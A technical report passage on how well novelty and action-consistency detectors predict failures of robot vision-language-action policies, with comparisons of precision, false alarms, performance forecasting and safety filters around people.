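If a policy succeeds 60% of the time, a detector that catches every failure can alarm in up to 67% of successful runs and still have at least half of its alarms be correct. That limit falls to about 5% for a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, and to 1% at 99%. In altered scenes, the two novelty detectors that monitored SmolVLA alarmed in over 60% of successful runs.

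The embedding of a more visually robust policy may change less when a new lamp appears. But a policy can also act correctly while its embedding still encodes the lamp, in which case the false alarms continue.

### Familiar compared with which data?

For a large pretrained policy, an engineer could take the reference data from the fine-tuning demonstrations or from the much larger pretraining collection. A new lamp would probably not stand out against the pretraining collection.

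Few engineers can make that choice, because most have no access to the larger collection. *FlowEval* (Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues, 2026) checked whether four model families had been pretrained on each of seven robot data sets. For some combinations, it could report only that it found no evidence of this, because the developers hadn't said either way.

Even with full access to the pretraining data, a detector that uses them as its reference could accept scenes the policy can no longer handle, because fine-tuning can erase some of what the policy learned from them. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) describes a generalist policy that became worse at its old tasks as it trained on a small new dataset. On the new task, its success dropped sharply when the experimenters moved objects, added distractors and changed the background. Such a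 detector might have accepted those scenes as familiar.

Engineers can also record new reference data on site. For a pretrained policy called Octo, *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* used 2,440 images of normal operation. Recording on site doesn't require access to anyone else's data, but the reference data is narrow again, so a new lamp would still look unfamiliar.

*FlowEval* avoids the choice by testing the model instead of searching its data. Many recent policies start from random noise and turn it into an action chunk by repeatedly predicting a direction of change. The method gives the policy the images from a successful demonstration in the new setting, starts from noise, and compares the predicted direction with the one that connects the noise to the demonstrated actions:

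$$L = \lVert \hat{u} - u \rVert^2, \qquad u = \epsilon - A^*$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $A^*$ is the demonstrated chunk and $\hat{u}$ is the policy's prediction. A small error means the demonstrated behaviour already fits the model. In all four families, errors were lower in settings that were part of pretraining than in settings that apparently were not.

This measure is closer to what an engineer wants to know than the distance between two images, because it uses correct actions for comparison. However, it requires successful demonstrations from the new setting, and scores for single demonstrations can be noisy. It can help engineers judge whether a policy suits a new bench, but not whether to stop the current run.

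### One novelty score on two policies

*VLA-FAIL* applies the same novelty score to a weaker and a stronger policy. For each step of the action chunk, it takes the features in the policy's last layer, just before they are converted into motions, and computes their Mahalanobis distance from the fine-tuning data, using a separate mean and covariance for each step. The score is the largest of these distances. Because the features also vary with the random noise that the policy starts from, the detector always uses the same noise.

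A second score measures how consistent the robot's plans are. It compares the overlapping parts of successive plans, as STAC does, but needs only one plan at a time. It divides the difference by the robot's speed, because a one-centimetre change matters more during a slow, precise motion than during a fast one.

The tests used about 9,600 LIBERO-Plus runs of each policy, in four groups of tasks. X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters, succeeded in 59% to 67% of its runs, depending on the task group. π0.5, which has 3.6 billion, succeeded in 77% to 90%. On average, X-VLA failed in 36% of its runs and π0.5 in 17%.

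The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages alarm precision over every share of failures a detector could be set to catch. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common failures are, and random scores give an area equal to the failure rate. The last three columns of the table give results at a threshold meant to produce alarms in 5% of successful runs. All figures are averages over the four groups, and the false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

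| Policy and score | Area under the curve | Failures caught | Successes with an alarm | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, novelty | 0.87 | 58% | 5% | 87% |
| π0.5, novelty | 0.64 | 72% | 6% | 70% |
| X-VLA, action consistency | 0.96 | 82% | 5% | 89% |
| π0.5, action consistency | 0.75 | 80% | 6% | 72% |

The columns for the novelty score and STAC seem to be swapped in the published table, so the threshold results for novelty given here come from the column labelled STAC. As labelled, novelty alone would catch more of X-VLA's failures than the combined detector, which is impossible because the combined detector alarms whenever either of its two scores does.

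At these thresholds, the novelty score detected a larger share of π0.5's failures than of X-VLA's, with nearly the same false-alarm rate. Its precision still fell from 87% on X-VLA to 70% on π0.5 because π0.5 failed less often. Combining X-VLA's detection and false-alarm rates in each group with π0.5's failure rates gives the novelty score an average precision of 71%. The same calculation for action consistency gives 73%, close to the actual 72%.

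Rarer failures explain less of the fall in the area under the curve. If the scores of successes and failures followed bell curves of equal width, the change in failure rates would lower the novelty score's area from 0.87 to about 0.74, which is a little over half of the actual fall. For action consistency, the change in failure rates would explain only about a quarter of the fall.

The remaining loss for action consistency may come from plan length. In these tests, π0.5 planned 5 actions at a time and X-VLA planned 20, so π0.5's successive plans had much less overlap to compare. For novelty, the figures suggest a stricter threshold would have raised precision very little, so some of π0.5's most unfamiliar-looking runs must have been successes, as we would expect if a robust policy was coping with strange scenes.

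The low false-alarm rates don't show that the novelty score is unaffected by lamps. The thresholds came from 100 successful runs per group in the altered scenes themselves, so calibration should produce a rate near 5%. The results also pool visual changes with new layouts and reworded instructions. The paper is inconsistent about the reference data, too. Its main text describes policies trained on ordinary LIBERO, but its appendix describes fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus data, which would have made many of the changes familiar.

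### Novelty as the only reason to halt

These results suggest that novelty should no longer be the sole trigger for alarms on a policy that copes well with visual change. Even when the threshold was set using 100 successful runs from the altered scenes, which an engineer rarely has, 30% of the alarms on π0.5 were false.

Still, a novelty detector can score the first image, before the arm moves. An action score is available only after the robot has planned at least twice, and often much later. If the robot is about to lift a full glass, stopping before the grasp is safer than stopping with the glass in the air.

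Halting early makes the most sense after a camera moves. Zhu and colleagues' detector flagged every moved camera, and even newer policies often fail after such a move. A bumped camera also stays out of position, so halting once to check its mount could prevent a series of failures.

The robot would interrupt people far less often if it asked once per change instead of once per run, and if the detector added the new scene to its reference data after a person approved it. For a robust policy, most of these questions would still turn out to be unnecessary, but each change would cause one interruption instead of hundreds.

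### Novelty as one input among several

How much novelty adds to an action score depends on how the detector combines them. FIPER requires both signals before it alarms, so novelty can only remove alarms. *VLA-FAIL* alarms on either one, so novelty can only add them. The results at the thresholds described above allow a rough count of what it adds in 1,000 runs:

| Effect of adding novelty to action consistency | X-VLA | π0.5 |
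|---|---|---|
| Extra failures caught | 29 | 13 |
| Extra successes stopped | 22 | 35 |

With X-VLA, most of the extra alarms are correct. With π0.5, they stop nearly three successful runs for each additional failure they catch, which is worthwhile only if a failure is much worse than an unnecessary stop.

Adding novelty also made warnings earlier for X-VLA but not for π0.5. The paper measures delay as the share of a run that passes before the alarm, counting a missed failure as a full run, and then takes the area under the delay curve across levels of precision. With novelty added, this area fell from 0.27 to 0.18 for X-VLA. For π0.5, it was 0.46 without novelty and 0.47 with it.

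The action score fails badly in some cases that averages hide. In one real-robot task, X-VLA had to put red cubes into a drawer and close it. The action score caught 40% of the failures, while novelty caught 96% and raised false alarms in 7% of the successes. The paper finds that novelty tends to help when a robot keeps retrying the same motion, because its plans then agree with each other even though it is making no progress. The unfamiliar drawer scenes had more cubes and different colours, so this isn't evidence about lamps. It does suggest that an action score alone misses failures that novelty can catch, even if novelty brings more and more false alarms.

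### Novelty as a guide to testing and data collection

A detector that is often wrong about single runs can still be useful for comparing conditions. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, used novelty to forecast how a policy would perform in changed conditions without running the robot there. Their method, RoboART, has four steps:

1. An image-editing model alters photographs from the start of normal runs, for example by making the light blue. A VLM picks the best of four attempts or rejects them all.
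2. The policy computes an embedding of each edited image, and the detector measures its average distance to the most similar normal images.
3. The detector flags images above a threshold, chosen so that the share of normal images it flags equals the policy's normal failure rate.
4. The forecast success rate is one minus the share of edited images flagged.

If a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold flags 35% of normal images. If that threshold then flags 60 of 100 images taken under blue light, the predicted success rate under blue light is 40%.

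This detector would be unusable as a trigger for halting the robot, because it would stop about a third of ordinary runs before they began. Nothing in the method ensures that the images it flags are the ones from which the robot would fail. A forecast only requires the total number of flags to match the total number of failures, so needless flags and missed failures can cancel out.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the forecasts with more than 500 real runs of two grasping policies. Both had learned from over 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and a pink table. The twelve changes were three colours of light, three table colours, four added objects, a person standing near the table, and a different table height.

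| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between forecast and real success | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error of the forecast success rate | 10 points | 19 points |

Each real success rate came from only about 20 runs, so chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 10 points. The forecasts for the first policy were therefore about as good as the test could show. Majumdar and colleagues consider 19 points roughly within the noise too, but that seems too high.

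RoboART also correctly predicted differences that are hard to guess, such as table height mattering far more than a person near the table. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference. But table height is a physical change, and the method was less certain to work for lighting because the edited images didn't show how shadows would move.

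The researchers then used the forecasts to decide where to collect data. They recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts for the first policy: blue light, a blue table and the new table height. After further training, success in those conditions was two to seven times as high as before. It was also two to five times as high under the other lights and table colours, for which they had collected no new data. They compared the policy only with its earlier version, so we can't tell whether any varied data would have done as well.

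Visual robustness could undermine this use as well. Both policies were fragile, and unfamiliar colours did hurt their performance. If a more robust policy's embedding still shifts under a new lamp, RoboART will predict a large drop in performance that doesn't happen. Majumdar and colleagues call this mismatch the "anomaly-to-failure gap", but they did not test a policy that tolerates most visual changes.

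*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, no longer relies on novelty. It calls the earlier forecasts heuristic because they use only the first image. The new system also edits the starting scene, but then generates video of the whole attempt. The policy reacts to each generated image, and a person judges whether the attempt succeeds.

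For the strongest policy, the videos predicted that added plush toys would do the least harm, a coloured cloth on the table would do more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would do the most. Real trials showed the same order. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but this is based on only a few kinds of change, and the predicted rates were too low overall. Objects can also appear from nowhere in the videos, which cover only eight seconds per attempt.

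Simulating the attempt has a clear advantage for robust policies because it can show the robot succeeding in a strange scene. No study has compared simulation with novelty scoring on the same policy. A novelty score needs neither a video nor a judge, so it may remain useful for a first pass over hundreds of possible changes. Both kinds of forecast need to be checked on real robots. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a policy update can make a new check necessary.

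*FlowEval* can help with the later decision of how much data to collect. It fine-tuned two models on 17 simulated tasks with 50, 150 or 500 demonstrations each. The scores before fine-tuning were associated with how much the extra demonstrations raised success.

### When the robot should stop although the task would succeed

So far this report has counted an alarm as false whenever the robot would have finished its task. That standard is wrong when a person reaches into the workspace. In one of the Gemini Robotics Team's simulated tests, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand on the way. The same thing happened when the team rebuilt the scene with props. A detector trained only to predict task failure could learn to ignore the hand.

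Policies that succeed more often don't necessarily behave more safely. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark that scores safety separately from success, finds that robots often complete a task while breaking a safety rule. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned policies on 37 simulated tasks with a moving human figure nearby. π0 had the highest success rate, 19%, compared with 10% for ACT, a simpler imitation policy. But ACT collided with the figure least often, in about 10% of runs, and kept the greatest distance from it. HARP-Bench counts any collision as a failure, so an alarm that prevented one by halting the robot would be correct under that benchmark.

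Novelty is a crude way to detect such hazards. A novelty alarm reacts to a harmless lamp as well as to a hand, and it may not react to hands at all if they often appeared in the demonstrations. A system that measures distance to obstacles is better suited. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that adjusts a policy's motions to keep the whole arm, and anything it holds, clear of nearby objects. In simulation, the filter raised π0.5's collision-avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%. The robot also completed more tasks with the filter, whereas a halt would have ended the task.

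Some safety filters avoid only hazards identified in advance. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a glass with its forearm while reaching for a dish. In its system, a VLM identifies the hazard before the run starts, and the filter then keeps the arm away from it, even if it moves. The filter would not avoid a different hazard that appeared partway through unless the VLM was queried again. A novelty score could trigger that query, and a false alarm would then add a few seconds of computation instead of stopping the robot.
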